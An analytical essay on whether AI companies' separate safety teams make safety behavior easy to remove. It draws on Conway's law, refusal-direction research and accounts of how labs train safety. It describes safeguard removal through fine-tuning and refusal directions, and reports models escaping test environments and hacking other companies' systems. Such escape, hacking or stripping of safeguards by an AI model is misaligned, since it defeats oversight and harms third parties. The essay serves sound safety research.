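# Do separate safety teams produce AI safety behavior that is easy to remove?

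## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

Companies that build large AI models often have separate teams for making the models more capable and for keeping them from causing harm. Critics of this arrangement argue that when a safety team receives a model others have built, any safety the team contributes will be an add-on that someone could easily remove.

Suppose one team at a company spends months training a model on a large part of the internet, until it can write code and explain chemistry. A second team then has a few weeks to make it safe. It collects several thousand harmful requests, writes a polite refusal to each, and trains the model on these pairs until it declines to explain how to make a bomb. The first team did nothing differently to prepare for this training, and the training didn't remove the chemistry the model had learned. If the refusals were added late,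 on top of everything else, perhaps they can be removed without affecting the rest.

Speaking to other safety researchers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024), in *AI*, called "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it assumes that somebody else supplies the system and the safety work starts afterwards. He compared this to an alien spaceship landing on Earth and humans having to make its contents safe. His complaint was about the design of AI in general. The claim about teams is narrower, and it needs separate evidence that the safety behavior is easy to remove and that the way the organization is set up is the cause.

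### How a model gets its safety behavior

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes them as the numbers that define a model's behavior by adjusting how it prioritizes different aspects of its input. When someone types a question, the computer combines the text with the parameters, layer after layer, and produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to an answer. The activations differ with every text, while the parameters normally stay the same. A person with full access to a model can alter either.

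Training sets a model's parameters in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the standard account. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in any particular way. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using less computing power but much more human labor. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or they reward some of its answers and penalize others, often based on human ratings. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and anyone who has obtained the parameters can do it, not just the developer.

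*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most production systems still rely for safety on post-training methods, which reshape a model's behavior after pretraining, and that evidence is growing that these methods are brittle. The best-studied safety behavior they produce is refusal, where the model answers a harmful request with something like "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". Safety behavior also includes anything else a model has learned from training to do to avoid harm.

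Companies rarely sell a model by itself. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A system may also include a classifier, which flags harmful requests or answers so that the system can block them. The classifier can be a separate model or a small detector that reads the main model's activations. Refusals and classifiers are both safeguards, and large developers use them together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists the alignment of the model itself alongside sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

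How easily a model's safeguards can be removed depends on who holds its parameters. With a closed model, the company keeps the parameters on its own servers and users send in text. Users can try wordings that get around the safeguards, known as jailbreaks, but they cannot retrain the model or switch off its classifiers unless the company lets them. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and change. Its new owner can leave out the classifier and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall it. A claim that safety behavior is easy to remove therefore has to specify who would be removing it. This matters for open-weight models because the best of them trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*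 (2026) therefore advises developers to estimate, before training, how much more dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. It cites evidence that this "safety gap" widens as models get larger.

### The four links

Taken apart, the criticism is a chain of four statements:

1. AI companies divide safety work and capability work between teams.
2. Because the teams are divided, the stages of work are divided too, and safety enters the model late, in a stage of its own.
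3. Because safety has its own stage, the resulting behavior is separable: someone can remove or change it while the rest of the model keeps working much as before.
4. Because the behavior is separable, it is fragile: a small or cheap change is enough to lose it, whether or not anyone intended the loss.

The criticism holds only if all four statements are true. If a reader gives the first an 80% chance of being true, and each later one an 80% chance if the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The 80% figure is made up to illustrate how an argument can be plausible at every step and still be more likely wrong than right.

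Organization charts and companies' own accounts can establish whether safety teams are separate, though the answer may soon change. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under the same vice president as research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). It was the second such move in less than two years. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, and split its work among existing teams, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Two models from the same company may therefore be developed under rather different structures, so anyone testing the claim has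 to know how the company was organized while each model was being trained.

The idea that separate safety teams lead to separate training stages would gain support if companies with such teams trained safety late, while companies with merged teams and similar budgets trained it earlier. Research on mirroring, the tendency of a product's technical structure to match that of the organization behind it, gives a general reason to expect something like this. Even one separate safety team whose work goes into pretraining would count against the idea, as would a merged team that still trains safety last. It is not technically hard for a separate team to contribute to pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to an existing pretraining mix, with no new algorithm and only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes inserting short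 verdicts, "Safe" or "Unsafe", into the pretraining text at regular intervals to label the passage just before. A safety team could prepare either kind of material and hand it over without any change in who reports to whom.

Only experiments on models can show whether training in separate stages makes safety behavior separable. Researchers remove the safety behavior and then test the model's other abilities. The behavior was separable if refusals collapse while scores in mathematics and general knowledge hold steady, but not if the model gets worse at everything. This test alone can't show that training safety late caused the separability, because neural networks might store many kinds of behavior in removable form, including behavior learned early. To show that, researchers would have to compare a model that learned safety late with one that learned it early, and find that the safety behavior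 is harder to remove from the model that learned it early.

Whether separable behavior is also fragile depends on how much effort and access it takes to remove. Researchers usually measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given test. They record it before and after a change of known size, such as a short round of fine-tuning. The critics are right on this point if behaviors that can be removed without damaging the model also tend to be easy to remove, but wrong if removing some of them takes great effort or access that most attackers lack.

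### Three senses of "separate"

People who make the criticism use "separate" to mean three different things, and it is easy to show separation in one sense and then argue as if it had been shown in another.

A safeguard can be separate because it is *a component outside the model*. In the notation of *Safety Context Injection* (2026), safety training changes the model's parameters from θ to θ′, so its answer to a request x becomes y = M(x; θ′), while a guard model leaves θ unchanged. In the paper's simpler design, the guard screens the request and attaches a short report before the request reaches the main model. We can't infer anything about the inside of the network from such a component. A company could put a classifier around a base model that has had no safety training, and that model would have neither a safety stage in its training history nor a safety part among its parameters.

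Safety can also be separate because it has *its own training stage*. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, a newsletter essay from May 2024, points out that researchers developed the method as a safety and alignment technique, and that it was also the key innovation that made ChatGPT useful to the general public. The stage has its own data and timing, but it changes the model itself and affects the assistant's behavior throughout. Undoing the whole stage would remove the refusals, but also much of what made people want to use the product.

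The remaining sense is *a localized part of the trained network*. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes the research behind this idea. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, and later work complicated the finding by identifying further directions and a distinct one for harmfulness. Whether refusal depends on one direction or several, a localized part does not need its own training stage. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, lists earlier methods that construct directions for topic and sentiment and use them to control what a model writes. Models learn sentiment from ordinary text, and no developer runs a separate training stage for it.

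A company's use of classifiers on its servers is no evidence that refusal is localized in its models. Finding a refusal direction also doesn't show when the model acquired it, let alone which team was responsible.

### Separable is not the same as fragile

A seat belt is separable but strong. Anyone with a wrench can remove it and the car will drive as well as before, but while installed it holds in a crash. A driver's habit of checking the mirror is the opposite. It can't be removed like a part, but a few months of driving on empty roads may be enough for it to fade.

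A classifier on a closed service is much like the seat belt. The company could switch it off without affecting the main model, but users can't. Whether they can fool it depends on how good it is. Being separate may even help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts from the premise that every safety technique fails under some conditions, and argues that several layers protect best when their failures are sufficiently uncorrelated. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10%. If the two fail independently, 1% get through. If they fail on exactly the same requests, 10% get through, the same as without the classifier. A safeguard that a different team built from different data might well fail in different places, which would be an argument for some division of labor.

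Like a habit that fades, safety behavior can weaken when a model is trained for some harmless purpose. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested for this by fine-tuning models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measuring safety before and after as 100 minus the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Safety held up less well in a model with ordinary safety post-training than in a version of the same model that had learned safety from a teacher model whose pretraining had included it. The experiment did not try to find and remove a safety component, so a loss of this kind is evidence that the behavior was fragile but does not show whether it was separable.

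### The rival explanation

Perhaps the way a company organizes its teams matters very little, because any behavior that a model learns late, briefly and from a narrow set of examples may be easy to remove, whoever teaches it. On this view, a researcher working alone who pretrained a small model and then briefly taught it to refuse, using a narrow set of examples, would end up with the same weak refusals as a company with a separate safety team.

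Labunets' results fit this explanation. In experiments on one small model, with about a billion parameters, refusals were easier to remove when they kept starting with the same words than when their openings varied. A merged team can get the wording of training examples wrong just as easily as a separate one.

Both explanations can be true, since divided teams may be why safety training comes late and stays narrow. The question is then whether a united team would have moved safety training earlier. It might not have, because pretraining takes weeks or months and an enormous number of chips, and even a well-integrated team won't want to repeat it to correct a bad refusal. *Safety Context Injection* notes that even ordinary safety training can be expensive to revise and may not keep pace with new jailbreaks. Every developer faces these problems, however its teams are organized. But people with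 a say over pretraining can try things there that a team that only works on the model afterward cannot, which seems to be part of what Chen had in mind at OpenAI.

Comparing united teams that train safety late with divided teams that train it early would help distinguish between the explanations. If the united teams' models lose their refusals as easily as other models do, and the divided teams' models keep theirs, then the timing and method of safety training explain how easily refusals are removed, and the division of teams matters only insofar as it determines that timing and method.

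## Do products mirror the organizations that build them?

Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that any organization that designs a system will produce a design shaped like its own lines of communication. This is the classic reason to expect divided teams to build a divided product. Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because it didn't prove its thesis, and the computing magazine *Datamation* published it instead. Fred Brooks then named the idea Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects.

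The argument starts with a manager who, before anyone designs the system, needs a rough idea of its parts in order to assign each one to a group. Parts that have to work together need an interface, which is an agreement about what passes between them, and their groups can only reach that agreement by talking. Groups that seldom talk can manage only simple interfaces, and groups that never talk can't build parts that rely on each other, except by luck. A diagram of the system, with a dot for each part and a line for each interface, will therefore match a diagram of the organization, with a dot for each group and a line between groups that negotiated. The one difference is that a group responsible for several parts appears as a single dot.

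This mirroring is stronger in larger organizations. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. Large organizations therefore restrict who talks to whom, usually along the chain of command. Conway thought this was why military-style organizations design systems that look like their organization charts.

Conway's neatest example is a research firm that assigned eight people to write two compilers, which are programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Five people wrote the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three wrote the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three. But the firm had estimated the difficulty of each job before assigning people, so perhaps the harder compiler needed more people and more phases. Conway also admitted in a footnote that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation.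 If every working interface is taken as proof that two groups negotiated, no product could contradict his claim. A test therefore has to measure the organization and the product separately.

### The same program, built twice

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, ran such a test on pairs of programs that do the same job but come from very different organizations. One program in each pair came from an open-source project, where volunteers in many countries contribute code and nobody has formal authority over them. The other came from a close-knit team, usually inside one company and at one site. If Conway was right, the scattered volunteers should have written the more modular program, meaning one whose parts depend less on each other.

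Pairs were hard to find because most open-source projects have only one or two developers and companies rarely show their code to outsiders. The researchers kept to successful open-source projects with at least 300 source files, the files in which programmers write code, and matched them with company programs of similar function and, where possible, similar size. For some of the company programs, they used code that the owners had later published, and analyzed the first published version.

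The researchers counted one file as depending on another if it called a function there, meaning it ran a piece of that file's code. Dependencies form chains. If file A calls C and C calls E, a change to E may force a change in A. To find these chains, the researchers put the direct calls into a square table M, with a 1 wherever one file calls another, and added up its powers, M⁰ + M¹ + M² and so on. M² shows the chains of two calls, M³ the chains of three, and M⁰ links each file to itself. The share of nonzero cells in the sum is the "propagation cost", the average percentage of a program's files that a change to one file could affect. In the paper's small example, six files make five calls between them, and 15 of the 36 cells are nonzero, for a propagation cost of 42%.

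| Type of program | Open-source project | Close-knit team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system (closer in size) | Linux, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

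The open-source program was more modular in all five comparisons, which would happen about 3% of the time if the type of organization made no difference. The widest gap, between the two finance programs, is about sixfold; an earlier working paper by MacCormack and colleagues had put the maximum at eightfold. Gnumeric was the least modular of the open-source programs, and when the researchers looked into its history, they found that one developer had made almost 40% of the changes and four had made about 70%. Its low modularity therefore fits the pattern, since a few developers did most of the work rather than a loose group of volunteers.

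The study is less clear about the cause. Volunteers may write loosely connected parts because they never meet, which would be Conway's explanation. Their leaders may also choose a modular design so that newcomers can contribute without understanding the whole program. Or volunteers may be drawn to projects that are already modular, in which case the product shaped the organization.

The result is also hard to apply to AI companies. By the study's standards, a company whose safety and capability teams share a building and a chief executive is close-knit, and close-knit organizations wrote the entangled programs. The critics' argument depends on whether a boundary between two teams inside one company affects the product's structure, which the study did not test. The study also did not treat modularity as a weakness. Programmers usually want it because it lets them repair one part without breaking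 the others.

### What 142 studies found

Much more research covers boundaries inside companies. Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies in *The mirroring hypothesis*, covering cars, aircraft, semiconductors and software, among other things. The hypothesis is a more careful version of Conway's law. If Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's depends on neither, then Bob and Alice should have some organizational tie, such as regular conversation, a shared office or a common employer, while Carol needs no tie to either. The hypothesis predicts only that ties and dependencies occur in the same places, and either could cause the other.

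Of the studies that checked whether this pattern occurs, 50 concerned firms and 18 concerned open collaborations, mostly open-source software:

| Setting | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Within one firm | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 |
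| **All studies of firms** | **35** | **11** | **4** |
| **Open collaborations** | **5** | **3** | **10** |

The 16 studies within single firms come closest to an AI company's situation, and 12 of them found mirroring. That is decent support, although they typically found that people talk more when the parts they work on depend on each other. The critics' argument also requires the reverse to be true, that teams that don't talk build parts that don't depend on each other.

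The open collaborations don't contradict the matched pairs, although they seem to at first. Four of the five supportive studies found much the same thing as MacCormack and colleagues, that open-source code is modular. The unsupportive studies mostly asked whether particular people stay with particular parts, and often they don't. Core developers work all over the program, and strangers work together on a problem for a few days and then leave. Colfer and Baldwin explain this by noting that everyone can see the code, change it and test the result, so developers can do much of their coordinating through the code instead of in meetings. Teams at an AI company who share code and test results could presumably do the same, and their organization chart would then be a poor guide to what they build.

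Mirroring doesn't always improve performance, either. The review covers 64 studies of how well firms performed, some of which count under more than one finding. Mirrored firms did well in 21 and badly in 6, while unmirrored firms did well in 13 and badly in 10. All 10 of those failures came from dividing the work into modules before anyone understood how the parts affected each other. Chrysler made a similar mistake when it gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers and left it to work alone. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications and the design failed, so the two companies started again, this time with daily phone calls. A safety team that receives a finished model and a list of things the model should refuse is in a somewhat similar position. But the wipers didn't work at all, so their failure isn't evidence that a separate team's safety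 behavior would be easy to remove.

Many firms avoid this by partial mirroring, where they divide the tasks but share knowledge across the boundaries. An aircraft maker might buy its engines from a supplier and still employ people who understand engines. Firms that did this performed well in all 20 studies of them, but Colfer and Baldwin point out that management scholars like to study successful companies, so the true success rate is probably lower. For an AI company, partial mirroring might mean a separate safety team whose members know pretraining well enough to ask for changes to it.

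In other cases, products don't mirror the organizations that build them at all. Some independent companies build tightly connected products together, relying on trust and the prospect of future business. Toyota, Honda and Nissan, for example, ran teaching programs at their suppliers' plants and set clear rules for sharing the savings. A single close-knit team can also build something modular. After open-source developers rejected the Mozilla browser's code as too complex, a team at Netscape made it more modular without changing what it did. This took deliberate effort, because modules planned inside a firm tend to become one interconnected system.

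Five studies describe a "mirroring trap", in which firms well organized around their current product missed innovations that cut across their departments. Makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips, lost their lead this way. If teaching safety during pretraining is an innovation of this kind, a company with separate teams may be slow to try it even though there is no technical obstacle. This seems to me the most useful point in the literature for the critics.

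### Nobody writes the weights

Conway's argument assumes that every part of a product has a designer, as a compiler phase or a windshield wiper does. But nobody writes the parameters of a language model. Engineers write the training program, and training sets the parameters. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes neural networks as starting out large and unorganized, then gradually acquiring structure that depends on patterns in the training data. Since no particular group designed each part of the model, the model's structure can't be compared with the organization's.

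The step about interfaces fails too. Programmers who never talk can't make their modules work together, but training can connect what two teams have taught a model without either team knowing. When a safety team teaches refusals to a model that has already learned chemistry, its training starts from the parameters the pretraining team produced and may well use what the model knows about explosives. The resulting refusals could be hard or easy to separate from the model's knowledge of chemistry.

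Teams do design the training data, the rules for rewarding answers, the order of the training stages and the filters placed around the model, and Conway's law applies to these much as it does to other engineering. When a pretraining team hands a file of parameters to a safety team, the file is about as simple an interface as two groups could have. Mirroring is therefore a fair reason to expect divided stages and separate classifiers, but only an indirect reason to expect a separate safety part inside the network. The division of teams would have to affect the data or the order of training, which would then have to affect the network's structure. A united team that used the same data in the same order should get much the same model.

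No published study appears to have tested whether a company's team structure shows up inside the networks it trains. Research on organizations that work with machine learning doesn't look inside the model. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organizations. In one case, four data scientists at an outside company trained a model for factory quality control and gave the product team a ready-made interface for sending it data and getting predictions back. The division between the two organizations separated the model from the rest of the product but did not divide the model itself. *From Horizontal Layering to Vertical Integration* (2026) extends Conway's law to AI, but it is about how companies should organize people who write software with AI's help.

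The closest thing to an experiment on this question used AI models in place of employees. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it couldn't do both. In some runs, one copy of a model wrote the whole program. In others, a manager copy split the work into eight modules and assigned each to a different copy. For the three most affected models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59, 36 and 35 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program. For two older or smaller models, the drop was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps between teams and single copies ranged from 3 to 17 points.

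Much of the sepsis gap came from copies keeping to their own modules. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it, and these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The same model did the work in both arrangements, a control that no study of human companies can match. But the product was ordinary written code, the researchers tested only Claude models, and they measured how safe the program was, not how easily someone could remove its safety behavior.

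The remedy that worked best was to put one copy in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, and to give the whole team a written statement of the safety goals. Making every copy responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the copies review each other's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

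## How do AI labs divide safety work, and where does it enter the model?

A developer can work on a model's safety at four points. It can choose or filter the text for pretraining, teach the model safe behavior in post-training, put classifiers around the finished model, or test the model before release and hold it back if it fails. Classifiers and tests don't change the model, unless the developer trains it further after it fails a test.

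AI companies rarely publish which team works on which stage of a model's development, which makes it hard to check whether separate teams lead to separate stages. Companies release system cards with their models to report tests and safeguards. These documents cover tests at length, training briefly and teams hardly at all. Most of what outsiders know about the teams comes from leaked memos, job advertisements and news reports.

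### OpenAI's teams

OpenAI often reorganizes its safety staff. In 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage resigned, and the Mission Alignment team ended in February 2026, after 16 months. These closures are weak evidence about how ChatGPT learns to refuse a request, since the teams mostly did long-term research or advised the company.

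The safety systems group, which Johannes Heidecke led from 2024 to July 2026, worked much closer to the product. The Next Web lists model alignment, rule-based rewards and tests for dangerous capabilities among Heidecke's responsibilities. Rule-based rewards are used in post-training to score a model's answers against written rules, such as a rule that a refusal shouldn't lecture the user. The capability tests help decide whether to release a model. One safety organization therefore worked at two of the four points.

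A smaller group called Model Behavior, with about 14 researchers, shaped the personality of OpenAI's models. In August 2025 OpenAI merged it into the larger Post Training group, and its members began reporting to that group's leader, Max Schwarzer. Model Behavior's founding leader, Joanne Jang, moved to a new research group. TechCrunch saw a memo about the merger, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) summarized TechCrunch's report. A model's personality is largely a product of post-training, so the team was probably already working at that stage before the merger.

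Job advertisements give a rough idea of what came next. An undated OpenAI posting, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, places a Personality & Model Behavior team inside a group called Personal AGI and lists the job under post-training. Another OpenAI posting, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, describes a team that trains agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. The team works on coding, computer use, factuality and "calibrated reasoning", which means being only as confident as the model has reason to be. Another company might make a safety team responsible for factuality and calibrated reasoning.

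The largest change was the July 2026 merger of safety and research, which put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Zeff reported in Wired that Glaese was already vice president of research and head of alignment. At least some alignment work was therefore already part of research, and the merger moved the rest of the safety organization there. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, replaced Heidecke as interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and had much less time between releases, so "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". The move fits the mirroring that Colfer and Baldwin found within most firms.

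The Preparedness team still had a head at that point, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The two sides in the dispute over whether OpenAI then disbanded the team disagree less than it seems. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI replied that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin observed that the newspaper had described the same arrangement. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness, and that this was the only change to the team. Specialists in each kind of risk now test for catastrophic capabilities and report to a head of safety, who reports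 to a head of research.

More safety leaders left during the same weeks, including OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of its safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also relayed a Wired report that the teams aligning the company's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization when those models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The timing alone doesn't show that the reorganization contributed to the incident.

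### Teams at the other four developers

Google moved some of its staff in the opposite direction. On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Google was gathering its AI leadership in California, where Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead the effort to deliver results quickly. It also reported that Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to a strategic role as chairman.

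Later that month, news emerged that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from DeepMind to global affairs, the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the transfer to early September and reported worries inside the company that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentioned a fear that the team would lose access.

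Google has other safety staff besides these 90 people. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, three of DeepMind's safety researchers, described a separate AI Safety and Alignment organization in August 2024. Its Gemini Safety group did the safety training for the then-current Gemini models, and its Frontier Safety group tested models for dangerous capabilities. If the work is still divided this way, the people who train Gemini to refuse are still at DeepMind, and the transfer mainly affects testing and policy.

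According to Anthropic's August 2025 post *Building safeguards for Claude*, its Safeguards team writes the rules on what customers may do with Claude, tests new models against those rules and runs the classifiers that enforce them after release. The team also works with the company's fine-tuning teams on how Claude should respond to difficult requests. For example, it consulted ThroughLine, which specializes in crisis support, about conversations involving self-harm, and passed what it learned to the people training the model. The team therefore contributes to post-training, testing and the classifiers that run outside the model.

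Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle, published its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 in a report signed by "Team Olmo", with no separate author for safety. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed the contributors to its report on DeepSeek-V3, the model it later turned into R1, in three groups: research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. Either developer may have people who work only on safety, but neither presents them as a separate team.

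### Safety in pretraining

Large developers do some safety work before or during pretraining, and most of what they disclose is filtering. OpenAI states in its preview card for GPT-5.6 that it uses safety classifiers to keep harmful or sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors, out of the training data. These classifiers are applied to documents before training starts, unlike those used on conversations in a chat product. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the European Union's AI Act required OpenAI to publish a summary of the training data. The *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the audio and video as filtered "for quality and safety".

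According to the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, the company removed text about hazardous biological knowledge from the pretraining data using filters it had built for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OpenAI therefore had a safety measure in pretraining at least two years before it placed its safety teams under research. This kind of case counts against the second link, although OpenAI has not identified the team that built the filters.

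Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists dataset filtering and "conditional pre-training" among its safety measures. Conditional pretraining usually means labeling passages by some quality, such as toxicity, much as *Beyond Safe Data* proposed. In August 2025, alignment researchers at Anthropic published experiments on filtering information about weapons of mass destruction out of pretraining data.

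Filtering pretraining data affects what a model knows, but doesn't teach it how to respond to requests. A model that has never read about nerve agents may be unable to help someone make one, but it may still try. A company can therefore split its safety work between stages, filtering the pretraining data carefully and leaving all the refusals to post-training.

OpenAI may have done more than filter the pre-training data for Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from "the composition of our pre-training data" to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, and describes the alignment work as spanning "the entire training stack". The change in composition could mean that OpenAI added text showing good behavior, or only that it removed more text.

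Astra came out about two months after Chen's memo. That leaves little time for pretraining and the steps after it, so OpenAI probably chose most of the pretraining data while Heidecke's organization was still separate from research. Astra still isn't a clear counterexample to the critics, even though OpenAI had divided teams and did safety work early in training. Glaese was already leading alignment from within research, and Glaese's staff may have been the ones who changed the data. If so, the people close to pretraining influenced it, as the critics would expect.

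### Safety in post-training

All five developers do safety work in post-training. They mix it with other training to different degrees.

Ai2 publishes its training data and copies of the model from each stage, so anyone can check the order. Olmo 3 first goes through pretraining on nearly 6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then two shorter stages, one on higher-quality material and one on long documents. Refusals come later, in the first stage of post-training, where the model learns them alongside ordinary skills. This stage uses worked examples of mathematics, coding and conversation, together with harmful requests that are refused and harmless requests that merely sound harmful and get helpful answers. The model then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning.

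DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, also describes the order of training. The company put its pretrained V3 model through two rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning, beginning with reasoning. To teach harmlessness, it trained a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. The last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the final 400. Of the five developers, DeepSeek comes closest to the critics' picture of safety as a late addition, though those 400 steps also taught the model to be more helpful.

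OpenAI gives no such sequence for Astra, but it describes several kinds of safety training. It has the model work through a large, varied set of examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Other training covers more specific problems, such as how to respond when a user shows signs of mental distress, or how an agent can recognize malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

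Some of this safety training happens inside the training for other skills. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on traps like this, but that its training "does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions" when they come up in other tasks. A model learning to write code can thus gain reward for solving a problem and lose it for breaking into something along the way. Because the same exercise teaches both, there is no separate safety stage to undo, at least for this kind of behavior.

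Anthropic's training is harder to place. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Later cards seem to have changed little. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card, titles its section on training "The Usual Model Training Summary". Anthropic was more forthcoming in January 2026, when it published a new constitution for Claude, a long document on the character and values it wants the model to have. The company said it uses the constitution at various stages of training and that Claude helps turn the text into training data, but it did not give the stages or the amounts.

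### Classifiers and other outside parts

Anthropic's newest products are the clearest example of an outside safeguard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The company used the same arrangement for versions 5 and 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) describes the 5.1 pair as two configurations of one model.

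When classifiers flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 as being on certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 on benchmarks where the classifiers didn't trigger and about the same as Opus 4.8 where they did.

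This safeguard is designed to be separable from the model. Anthropic lifts it for some customers, though only in some areas, and the model works as before. But Mythos keeps whatever safety behavior both models learned in post-training.

DeepSeek uses a simpler system for its own chat service. The system first checks a user's message against a list of risky keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with instructions to judge the risk, and it can then withdraw the answer. The open-weight release of R1 doesn't include this system, and in its paper, DeepSeek advises anyone who runs the model to set up something similar.

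At OpenAI, the systems outside the model and the model's trained behavior partly depend on each other. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, for instance by refusing romantic roleplay. Something outside the conversation has to supply the prediction, and the model has to act on it. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A flag has no effect unless the model has learned to respond to it, and the model doesn't apply the stricter behavior without the flag. If one team builds the flagging system and another trains the model, they need to agree on how the model should respond to flags, as well as share the finished parameters.

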